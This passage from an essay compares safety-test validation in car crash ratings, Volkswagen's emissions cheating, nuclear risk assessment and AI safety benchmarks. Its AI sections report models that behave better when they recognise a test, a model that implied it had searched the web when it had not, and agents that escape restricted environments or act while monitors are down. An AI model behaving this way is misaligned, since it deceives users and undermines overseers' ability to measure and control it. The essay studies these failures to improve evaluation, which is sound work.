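The head and neck score showed no useful relationship with deaths. All but two of the vehicles had a good score, so there was too little variation to conclude that head injuries are unimportant. The same lack of variation made South Africa's mine ratings hard to evaluate.

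### Front ratings in America and Europe

Head-on collisions give researchers a better comparison because both cars are in the same crash, so it hardly matters which driver was more careful. Since 1978, NHTSA has based its ratings on crashing cars into a rigid wall at 35 mph, and Kahane describes how the agency used head-on collisions to check those ratings.

Weight and age have large effects in these collisions, so NHTSA first calculated each driver's expected risk of death if the two cars were equally protective for their weight. In the formula below, *W* is a car's weight, *A* is its driver's age, and *F* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man:

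expected risk for driver 1 = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

x = 0.616 − 5.427 ln(W₁/W₂) + 0.0531(A₁ − A₂) + 0.34(F₁ − F₂)

If 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars collide with 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars, and everyone wears a seat belt, the formula predicts that 9 of the men and 97 of the women will die in 100 fatal collisions. A comparison that ignored weight and age would make the men's cars look much safer.

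NHTSA then looked for cars whose drivers died less often than the formula predicted. In 125 collisions, one car had kept the dummy's chest acceleration to 56 g or less in the test and the other had not. Drivers of the better-scoring cars had 19% fewer deaths than predicted. All the drivers wore belts and almost none of the cars had air bags, so the result may not apply to unbelted drivers or modern cars.

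Other studies compared ratings with deaths in different sets of crashes. Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) examined IIHS's first front test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. Teoh and Monfort's *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (2023) examined a later version, in which only 25% of the width hits the barrier. Lie and Tingvall (2002) studied the star ratings of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme.

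| Test | Cars compared | Crashes counted | Reduction in risk to the driver or occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS side | Good and poor | Left-side | 70% fewer deaths |
| IIHS front, 40% overlap | Good and poor | Head-on | 74% lower odds of death |
| IIHS front, 40% overlap | Good and poor | All two-vehicle | 34% lower odds of death, not statistically significant |
| IIHS front, 25% overlap | Good and poor | All frontal | 12% fewer deaths |
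| NHTSA front | Lower and higher chest acceleration | Head-on, belted drivers | 19% fewer deaths |
| Euro NCAP | 3–4 stars and 2 or none | Car-to-car | About 30% fewer severe or fatal injuries |

The differences depend partly on how closely the crashes resemble the test. Farmer's ratings predicted deaths much better in head-on crashes than in two-vehicle crashes generally. The reduction of only 12% for the newer front test could also be partly due to counting deaths in frontal crashes unlike the test. If a quarter of frontal deaths came from crashes like the test, and a good rating halved those deaths but no others, total frontal deaths would fall by only 12.5%.

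Many serious crashes also differ from the test behind NHTSA's ratings. From 1994 to 2015, crashes about as violent as that test caused only 8.6% of the severe injuries to belted people in frontal crashes. GAO compared predicted injury risks with the death rates of belted drivers in one- and two-car frontal crashes, and judged that the ratings had limited ability to predict protection. *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007) describes a later analysis, which found that crash tests predicted drivers' deaths in cars but not in trucks.

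The European results are mixed as well. Tingvall found no significant difference in minor injuries and warned that the relationship might not hold for individual models. In a later comparison, five-star cars had a 40% lower risk of fatal injury than two-star cars. But an analysis of 1,259 casualties from British crashes similar to the tests found no significant relationship between test results and deaths or serious injuries. In one part of the analysis, the confidence interval ran from an 80% reduction in the odds to a 70% increase, so the data could not rule out a large effect in either direction.

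### How many lives the ratings saved

For the thirtieth anniversary of its crash tests, IIHS estimated that better performance in them saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, asked how many people would have died if the share of rated cars with a good rating had stayed at its initial level:

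lives saved = deaths × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

Here *E* is the effectiveness of a good rating compared with any lower one, *G* is the share of rated cars on the road with a good rating that year, and *G₀* is the initial share. If 1,000 people die in a year, a good rating halves the risk, and the share of cars with a good rating has risen from 20% to 80%, the formula gives 500 lives saved, because 1,500 people would have died at the initial share.

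The first front test accounts for 24,920 of the lives, the side test for 18,224, and the later front tests and the roof test for the rest. Unlike the earlier studies, this estimate doesn't adjust for the driver's age or the car's weight, although Schumacher and colleagues note that most of their effectiveness figures are close to the adjusted ones.

A larger uncertainty is whether the tests caused the improvement. The calculation attributes the whole increase in good ratings to IIHS, but some of it could have come from federal rules, NHTSA's ratings or engineers' own progress. Schumacher and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by limiting parts of the analysis to cars with particular safety features. NHTSA attributes no saved lives to IIHS's ratings and almost none to its own. Kahane explains that crediting the ratings could count the same lives twice, because the agency had already attributed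 them to air bags and other technologies.

IIHS also values the lives at $538 billion, almost 900 times what insurers contributed to the institute and its affiliate. That ratio leaves out what carmakers and buyers paid for the safety improvements, so it is not the return on making cars safer.

### Designing for the test

Even a valid test can become less useful once carmakers know what it involves, because they may improve their results without improving protection in crashes that differ slightly from the test. IIHS found an example after it introduced its driver-side 25% overlap test in 2012. Carmakers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

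IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes running the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The crash pushed the RAV4's structure 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver-side test had, and a door came open.

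The driver-side ratings could still be accurate for drivers, but they didn't necessarily apply to front passengers. Inspection alone wouldn't have revealed the problem, because some of the cars with weaker passenger-side protection looked symmetrical with their bumper covers removed. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if this let them improve more vehicles quickly. It added a passenger-side test in 2017.

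In the older 40% overlap test, the two SUVs that IIHS checked performed well on both sides. Many models are sold worldwide, including in countries that drive on the left, where the other side is tested. A carmaker has less reason to design for one version of a test if it must also pass several others.

Euro NCAP has widened its tests in response. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, the 2026 scheme includes both low- and high-severity impacts and takes differences in age and body size into account. Low-severity tests are useful because a belt or air bag stiff enough for a violent crash may be too stiff for a frail person in a milder one. Computer simulations let Euro NCAP check more situations than it could afford to test with real cars.

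A test also becomes less informative when almost every product passes. In IIHS side-impact tests, 17% of the vehicles tested in 2003 earned a good rating, and all of those tested in 2010 did. This may be a sign of success, but the rating no longer helps buyers choose between new cars. IIHS dropped its roof test in 2022 for this reason, and because federal rules had caught up.

The measurements behind a crash rating can still help predict deaths when most cars get the same rating. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that 10 cm less intrusion at the pillar between the doors was associated with a 30% lower risk of death for the driver. Most other measurements also predicted deaths, even though at least three-quarters of the cars were already in the good range. IIHS could therefore raise the threshold without inventing a new measure. It has since introduced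 tougher versions of its side test and its original front test.

### Volkswagen and the test that cars could detect

The problem is worse when a product can detect the test, because it can then meet the standard during the test and fail it in normal use. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the standard laboratory test from signals such as speed, steering position and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs.

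Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, commissioned the work and published it in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. US authorities investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

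The SUVs that IIHS tested protected their drivers in the test crash and would have done so in a similar crash on the road. The Volkswagens' laboratory results, however, did not show how the same cars would behave on a similar drive outside the laboratory. Repeating the test more often or setting a lower emissions limit would not have exposed the deception.

US regulators responded by adding tests that carmakers couldn't predict. From September 2017, the European Union required new car models to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. It initially allowed them to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable instruments measure less precisely. Carmakers can still design for the permitted range of temperatures and driving styles, but that range covers far more situations than one fixed laboratory cycle.

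### What AI safety benchmarks measure

Developers test AI models before release with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A safety benchmark might contain several hundred requests for dangerous information and measure how many the model refuses. Developers also run broader evaluations in which experts or other models try to make the model misbehave. Safety frameworks often rely on these results.

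A test result predicts harm only if the model behaves similarly in use and that behaviour leads to harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that people often treat measures such as refusal rates as real outcomes. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score, which measures offensive language, doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

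The benchmarks mostly test for failures that researchers already know about. Yu and colleagues classified 81% of the 210 benchmarks as tests of known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 were designed to find new examples of anticipated risks, and only two were designed to find entirely unforeseen behaviour. Just 72 listed the risks they left out. A developer that trains a model against these known risks may therefore repeat the mistake of strengthening only the tested side.

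The benchmarks also rarely measure how severe a harm is. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of them relied mainly or only on the share of responses that passed or failed. Such a measure could count a rude joke and usable instructions for a poison equally. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of these gave a principled reason for their levels.

One partial remedy is to account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, they combined benchmark results with WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

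| Type of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Estimated unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |

Judging by the benchmark alone, the model was about twice as likely to fail on hate as on self-harm. After accounting for exposure, the estimated number of failures is about six times as high for hate as for self-harm. This estimate assumes that real users phrase their requests much like those in the benchmark. It also doesn't compare the harm from the two kinds of failure, and a single failure on self-harm could lead to a death.

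Researchers can also build tests from real incidents. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, used 13 incidents involving education to generate 65 unsafe requests, most about cheating, and added 65 safe ones. Three versions of Llama Guard, a filter for unsafe requests, caught only about half of the unsafe ones. Using real incidents makes the test more realistic, but its mix of requests depends on which incidents were recorded in databases. Kong didn't test whether schools that used a better-scoring filter had fewer problems.

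### Models that recognise tests

AI models can often tell when someone is testing them. By 2025, leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect emissions tests, but AI models can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it.

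Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes its behaviour, and some experiments suggest it does. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's replay of a test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project, newer models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

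Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Tests will then show it misbehaving 0.4% of the time. If the next version is equally bad in real use but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.1%. The developer would report a 75% improvement even though the model misbehaved just as often in real use.

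More realistic tests should reduce the problem, but evaluators may not know whether a test is realistic enough, because a model may detect it without saying so. The most direct check is therefore to measure behaviour in use and compare it with behaviour in the test, which is how Volkswagen was exposed.

### What developers' usage data could show

For each model and type of misbehaviour, AI developers could compare the rate in a laboratory test with the rate in a random sample of real conversations. If models with better scores also misbehaved less in use, the test would have some predictive validity. Developers already have much of the data, since they know how each model scored before release and often have records of what it did afterwards if it runs on their own servers.

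Different models attract different users, just as different cars attract different drivers. A coding model may receive more requests about computer break-ins than a general chatbot, so it could look worse even if its safeguards were equally good. Replaying the same conversation with two models would remove this difference in requests, much as a head-on collision puts two cars in the same crash.

In December 2025, OpenAI described a method in which researchers took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model rewrite the final reply. The method revealed that GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for the answer, a problem existing tests had missed. Because the conversations came from real users, the model also had fewer clues that it was in a test. But the method can't show how the user would have responded to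 the new reply, and testing an agent that deletes files or sends messages requires a simulated environment, which may look artificial to the model.

Measuring rare misbehaviour requires large samples. Suppose one model misbehaves 40 times in a million conversations and another 20 times. The estimated reduction is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 71%. People can't read two million conversations, so another model would have to do most of the checking. If that model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would add about 100 false cases to each million. The totals would be 140 and 120, an apparent reduction of only 14%. People would need to review the flagged conversations, while protecting users' privacy, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many cases the model had missed.

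Such a study would show whether a test predicts behaviour, but not whether it predicts harm. IIHS could use FARS to look up who had died, but AI researchers would have to link usage logs to follow-up surveys, hospital records or incident reports that identify the model, at least for a sample of consenting users.

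## Checking predicted accident rates against accidents and near misses

Researchers could compare crash ratings with real deaths because thousands of drivers die every year. Nuclear plants have very few serious accidents, yet their regulators set unusually precise safety targets. International guidelines limit the expected rate of severe damage to a reactor's core to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) at older plants and 1 in 100,000 at new ones. No plant could run long enough to demonstrate either rate, so engineers calculate it from how often pumps and valves fail and people make mistakes. A plant can therefore meet the target and still be unsafe if the calculation is wrong.

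### Calculating an accident rate

Engineers call this calculation a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report by NRC staff (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), explains that a PRA identifies what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

Analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and shows what follows if each safeguard works or fails. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average. Its diesel generators then fail to start 1% of the time. If they fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core, but the pump fails 2% of the time.

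| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Outcome | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not needed | Safe | 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 |
| Fail | Works | Safe | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.00049 |
| Fail | Fails | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001 |

The last row is a rate of 1 in 100,000. Adding up the rates of all the sequences that end in core damage gives the plant's core damage frequency. A real PRA has many sequences. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) describe the PRA for Leibstadt, a Swiss plant where one of them works. That PRA includes more than 200 initiating events and 21,730 basic failures and errors, and has over 10,000 pages of documentation.

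Core damage means that enough fuel has overheated to threaten public health if its radioactive material escaped. It is sometimes a poor proxy for harm. The accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Chernobyl in 1986 both damaged the core, but by Siu and colleagues' figures Chernobyl released about two million times as much radioactive iodine. The NRC's underlying goal is that accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of a prompt death or of dying from cancer, but the agency uses core damage frequency because it is easier to calculate.

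Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) recounts that General Electric calculated a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe in 1966 by multiplying the failure rates of three subsystems, each of which would fail once in 100 years. Raju applies the same reasoning to the Fukushima plant in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each independently had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that 12 would fail together would be about 1 in 100 billion. But the tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of them at once.

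Modern PRAs do include shared causes. Leibstadt's has 350 groups of components that a single cause could disable. But leaving out even one shared cause can make the estimated risk much too low. Suppose that, in the invented example, one power loss in 20 comes from a flood that also disables the generators. The generators then fail in about 6% of power losses, and the core damage frequency is six times as high as the event tree's estimate. In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue that the usual calculation also tends to be too optimistic because it assumes that safeguards are as likely to work when something goes wrong as at any other time.

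### Counting the accidents

The most direct check is to compare the calculated rate with the number of accidents. By 2018 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues point out that a rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year predicts 0.15 core-damage accidents in that time, with an 86% chance of none. The looser limit for older plants predicts 1.5. Five commercial reactors had suffered core damage by then: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This is a rate of 3.3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 10 in 10,000.

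Raju uses a longer list of eight accidents, adding two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, and compares it with what manufacturers claim for new designs. Areva gave a core damage frequency of about 7 in 10 million for its EPR reactor, and Westinghouse gave 5 in 10 million for its AP1000. Raju starts by treating every possible accident rate as equally plausible and then updates on the record with Bayes' theorem. If *n* accidents have happened in *T* reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is no higher than a claimed rate *λ* is approximately

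(*λT*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*n* + 1)!

provided that *λT* is small. For the EPR, *λT* is 0.011 and *n* is 8, so the probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Raju concludes that the accident record gives overwhelming evidence that PRA is seriously flawed.

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how one counts accidents. The table shows the chance of at least a given number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, assuming that accidents are independent and every reactor has the same accident rate.

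| Accidents counted | If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Fukushima counted once) | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 (Fukushima's reactors counted separately) | 1 in 54 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 8 (Raju's list) | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 180 billion |

Raju counts the three Fukushima reactors separately because each contributed its own years of operation to the total. That is right for calculating the average rate per reactor-year, but the same tsunami caused all three accidents, so treating them as independent exaggerates how surprising the record is. Counting Fukushima once is fairer for that purpose. The record then still contradicts an average of 1 in 100,000 for all reactors to date, but it is compatible with 1 in 10,000. When Raju repeats the calculation this way, the probability for the EPR rises only to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

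Siu and colleagues object to dividing accidents by reactor-years at all, because it treats reactors as interchangeable when they have different designs and sites, and operators have changed them since Three Mile Island. They were answering similar estimates that other researchers published after Fukushima, which ranged from 1 to 20 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years depending on which accidents and reactors the researchers counted. Recent probabilistic risk assessments for 61 American reactors gave core damage frequencies between 0.04 and 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a median of 0.5.

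The American record alone doesn't refute those American estimates. The median rate predicts 0.19 accidents over the 3,840 reactor-years that Siu and colleagues count. There was one accident, and if the median rate were correct, the chance of at least one would have been 17%.

The objection is even stronger against Raju's comparison, because none of the eight accidents involved an EPR or an AP1000. Raju anticipates this by letting the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gains experience, and still finds a probability of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the EPR. But this version assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer. Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than the historical average by Raju's count, so the assumption rules out most of the improvement Areva claims. The record doesn't support the manufacturers' figures, but it can't refute them with nearly as much confidence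 as Raju reports.

A claimed accident rate is much easier to refute when the accident record covers the same product as the claim. Raju cites Boeing's estimate that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. Batteries vented smoke twice in the first 52,000 hours, compared with the 0.005 events expected at the estimated rate.

The NRC staff's position also has a weakness, because if every plant is different and keeps changing, no accident elsewhere could count as evidence against a particular plant's PRA. Siu and colleagues write that PRAs "do not make predictions". They compare a PRA to a calculation of the odds for two dice, where 7 is the most likely total but others are possible. A single double six wouldn't prove the calculation wrong, but several in a row would be a reason to check the dice. Siu and colleagues concede that a large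 gap between PRAs and the worldwide record should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

Pooling data works better for components, since a pump at one plant is much like a pump at another. NRC studies found that the failure rates in PRAs broadly agreed with operating experience, and that calculated and observed reliability were reasonably consistent for four of the five types of safety system they compared. Early PRAs relied on expert guesses for how often initiating events occur, and these guesses were too high. There is therefore good evidence for many of the numbers in the event trees, but much less evidence that the trees contain all the important branches.

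### Learning from near misses

Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they can provide more information. In nuclear safety, a precursor is an event that didn't damage the core but would have if something else had also gone wrong. One happened at Fukushima Daini, a few miles from the plant that melted down. The same earthquake and tsunami left it with only one of its four outside power lines, but the operators managed to cool the reactors.

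For each precursor, analysts estimate the conditional probability of core damage, meaning the chance that the event would have led to core damage given what had already failed. The sum of these probabilities is roughly the number of accidents one would expect from such a run of events. Dividing it by reactor-years gives an estimated accident rate:

accident rate ≈ sum of conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years

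Suppose that plants like the one in the invented example run for 2,000 reactor-years. They lose outside power 100 times, and once the generators also fail but the pump prevents core damage. The conditional probability of core damage for that event is 0.02, the chance that the pump would have failed too. Dividing by 2,000 reactor-years gives 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the same as the event tree. If the generators had failed five times, the estimate would have been 5 in 100,000, and the engineers would have had reason to think that generators were less reliable than they had assumed.

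Analysts can easily count the same risk twice. The other 99 power losses could also have ended in core damage, each with a probability of 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002. Adding these probabilities brings the sum to 0.0398 and the estimated rate to 2 in 100,000, which is double the correct figure. The 0.0002 already allows for the chance that the generators fail, so analysts shouldn't add a higher score for the one time they did. Wheatley and colleagues raise a similar problem with Three Mile Island. The NRC gave the accident a conditional probability of 1 because the core did melt, but a stuck valve might have closed in time, so a score of 1 overstates the risk.

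The first major American precursor report appeared in 1982 and covered 1969 to 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC estimate of 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for that period. The first comprehensive PRA, the Rasmussen report of 1975, had put the rate at 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, which is 46 times lower. Three Mile Island probably accounts for at least half of the precursor estimate, so the comparison depends heavily on one accident.

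Wheatley and colleagues estimate an American rate of 0.6 in 10,000 from 1980 onwards, close to what PRAs give. They attribute the improvement to the changes that followed Three Mile Island. For northern and western Europe and Canada, they estimate 1.1 in 10,000 over the whole history. For Japan, South Korea and India, they estimate 1.4 in 10,000 excluding the events caused by the 2011 tsunami, and 13.5 in 10,000 including them. The estimates outside the United States are rough because the researchers had to convert ratings on an international severity scale into probabilities.

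The NRC still runs its precursor programme, and *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes its results for 2024. The NRC received 165 event reports from plant operators that year. Staff screened out 141 of them and analysed the other 24, of which nine were precursors. They also found a tenth precursor, which the plant had not reported, through an inspection.

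To count as a precursor, an event must usually have raised the chance of core damage by at least 1 in a million. Some plants have a higher threshold for events that disrupt normal operation. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million but didn't count because the threshold there was 18 in a million. A power loss at the South Texas plant counted with a score of 4 in a million. Adding up only the official precursors therefore leaves out some events that were riskier than some it includes.

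From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Hunter found no significant increase in precursors and takes this as a sign that safety management and oversight are working. But when two events account for most of the risk, a statistical test could easily miss a large change in total risk. Emergency diesel generator failures had become more common, with 16 precursors in three years, which equalled the record. No event at a commercial plant in the 2025 fiscal year met the criteria for the "abnormal occurrences" that the NRC must report to Congress (Federal Register, 2026).

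Even the ten-year total gives a surprisingly low accident rate. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the United States has 95 reactors, including one that has yet to restart, so a decade gives roughly 950 reactor-years. If the two worst precursors each scored below 1 in 1,000, all 74 together imply at most about 3 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, compared with 50 in the median American PRA. But PRAs include earthquakes and floods that are too rare to expect in any given decade, while near misses reveal only the risk from events that have happened. The plants therefore aren't necessarily safer than the PRAs suggest.

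### Using the model to test itself

A more basic problem with precursor analysis is that a mistake in the NRC's PRA models can affect both the prediction and the test. NRC staff use those models in their own analyses of near misses, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page.

If the steam-driven pump in the example fails 20% of the time instead of 2%, the true core damage frequency is 1 in 10,000. The event tree still gives 1 in 100,000, and so does the near miss with the failed generators, because the analysts use the same 2% to score it. The two estimates agree, but both are ten times too low.

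The near misses test how often power fails and how often the generators don't start, since the plants have counted those events. They provide much less information about safeguards that held. The agreement between Wheatley and colleagues' estimate for recent decades and current PRAs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The improvement since 1979 is more convincing, because an error in the pump's failure rate would raise both periods' estimates or lower both, provided that analysts scored the two periods in the same way. The NRC also uses the programme's findings to correct its models, which should improve them but makes later near misses a less independent test.

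Analysts can use near misses to test whether a model is complete without relying on its probabilities. They only need to check whether the model included the path that each event followed. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the NRC's models missed about 30% of the American precursors from 2000 to 2010 that carried non-negligible risk.

The models may have missed more or less than 30% of the risk. Missing 30% would make the true accident rate about 1.4 times the calculated rate, a small error by the standards of PRA, where the uncertainty range usually spans at least a factor of ten. But the missing paths could be riskier than the rest, since nobody had planned for them. The Rasmussen report gave fires only a cursory analysis, and analysts developed detailed fire models only after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. A French study later showed that the risk of core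 damage while a reactor is shut down, a state that PRAs had largely ignored, could be comparable to the risk during operation. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that published uncertainty ranges typically leave out errors in the model and scenarios beyond its scope.

### Risk models and near misses for AI

A few researchers have started to produce similar numbers for AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell to 0.4% if governments and developers then adopted safeguards that included screening orders for synthetic DNA. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the safeguards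 would cut the risk by about 73%.

The record of epidemics could hardly test this prediction, because a decade without such an epidemic would be likely whether the yearly risk were 0.3% (a 97% chance) or 1.5% (an 86% chance). The experts also had no data comparable to pump failure rates on which to base their estimates.

In 2025, SaferAI, another non-profit, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each one divides an attack into steps and contains estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do. Human experts and language models standing in for experts made these estimates using AI models' benchmark scores. The results suggest that AI makes attacks faster and more effective. Cyberattacks are common enough that researchers could check some of the estimates against investigations of real break-ins, but they would need to know which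 attackers had used AI.

A precursor analysis would need a clear definition of the accident. For example, the accident might be an AI agent taking over computers outside its developer's control and keeping them despite attempts to stop it. The initiating event would then be an attempt to leave a restricted environment, and the safeguards might be a network block, an automated monitor and staff who can shut the agent down. The Hugging Face breach would be a precursor, since the models got past the network restrictions but this accident didn't follow. The three cases that Anthropic found when it reviewed its own tests might also be precursors.

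AI developers could also record periods when a safeguard was out of action. The NRC scores such periods even if the safeguard was never needed during them. An AI developer might discover, for instance, that a monitor had been off for three weeks while thousands of agents were running. For misuse, a precursor could be a conversation in which someone obtained usable instructions for a weapon but never tried to build it.

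Nobody can yet give these events conditional probabilities that would persuade a sceptic. One analyst might say that a breach like the one at Hugging Face had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming the accident defined above, and another 1 in 100,000. For four such events, the expected number of accidents would be 0.04 or 0.00004, and no existing data could settle which was closer. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that it can be useful to learn why a nuclear method wouldn't work for AI. There are several reasons why this one wouldn't.

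Engineers know how often diesel generators fail because plants test them regularly and use similar generators for decades. AI developers replace their models and monitors much faster, so a failure rate measured last year could be badly wrong for the current system. The NRC staff's objection to pooling data from old and new reactors is therefore even stronger for AI.

AI safeguards may also fail together. A model capable enough to get past a network block is probably better at evading a monitor too, and a monitor built from the same model may have the same blind spots. If two safeguards each fail in 1% of attempts, both fail in 1 attempt in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but in 1 in 100 if they always fail in the same attempts. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore make the predicted accident rate 100 times too low.

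A hacker might also time an attempt for when a monitor is down, and so might an AI agent that can tell when nobody is watching, whereas the timing of an earthquake doesn't depend on whether a generator is under repair. Wortman and colleagues criticise the assumption that safeguards are as reliable when trouble arrives as at other times. That assumption would be even harder to defend if attempts were timed this way.

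The later branches of the event tree are much less certain for AI than for nuclear reactors. Physics lets engineers calculate how an uncooled core heats up, and past accidents have provided measurements. At Three Mile Island, about 40 minutes passed between the first exposure of the fuel and the start of melting. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what an AI agent would do after taking over outside computers, or how quickly people could stop it.

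Some parts of the method don't need these probabilities. Developers could run thousands of simulated escape attempts against each new monitor and publish how often the attempts defeated the monitor, the network block, and both together. If some models behaved better because they recognised the test, the results would understate the problem. Developers could also publish their event trees before releasing a model, so that outsiders could compare later incidents with them. If three of the next ten incidents followed paths that no tree had included, the developers would learn what the NRC learned about its own models, without anyone having to guess how close each incident came to disaster.

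## How much safety a record without failures can prove

Nuclear engineers can learn from near misses, but the software that flies an airliner may run for years without failing at all. Its makers would like to treat that record as proof of safety, and how much it proves depends mostly on how long it is.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has the same small probability *p* of failing in every trial, and that the trials are independent. A trial could be a flight, a mile or a task. The chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

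(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

Aviation authorities want fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from a critical aircraft system. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that even at that rate, one system would have a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The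 fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, so the test would need about 30 times as many hours.

### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long engineers would have to wait for the first failure of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the wait would average 114 years, and test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

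Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the falling failure rate does not make the wait practical, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

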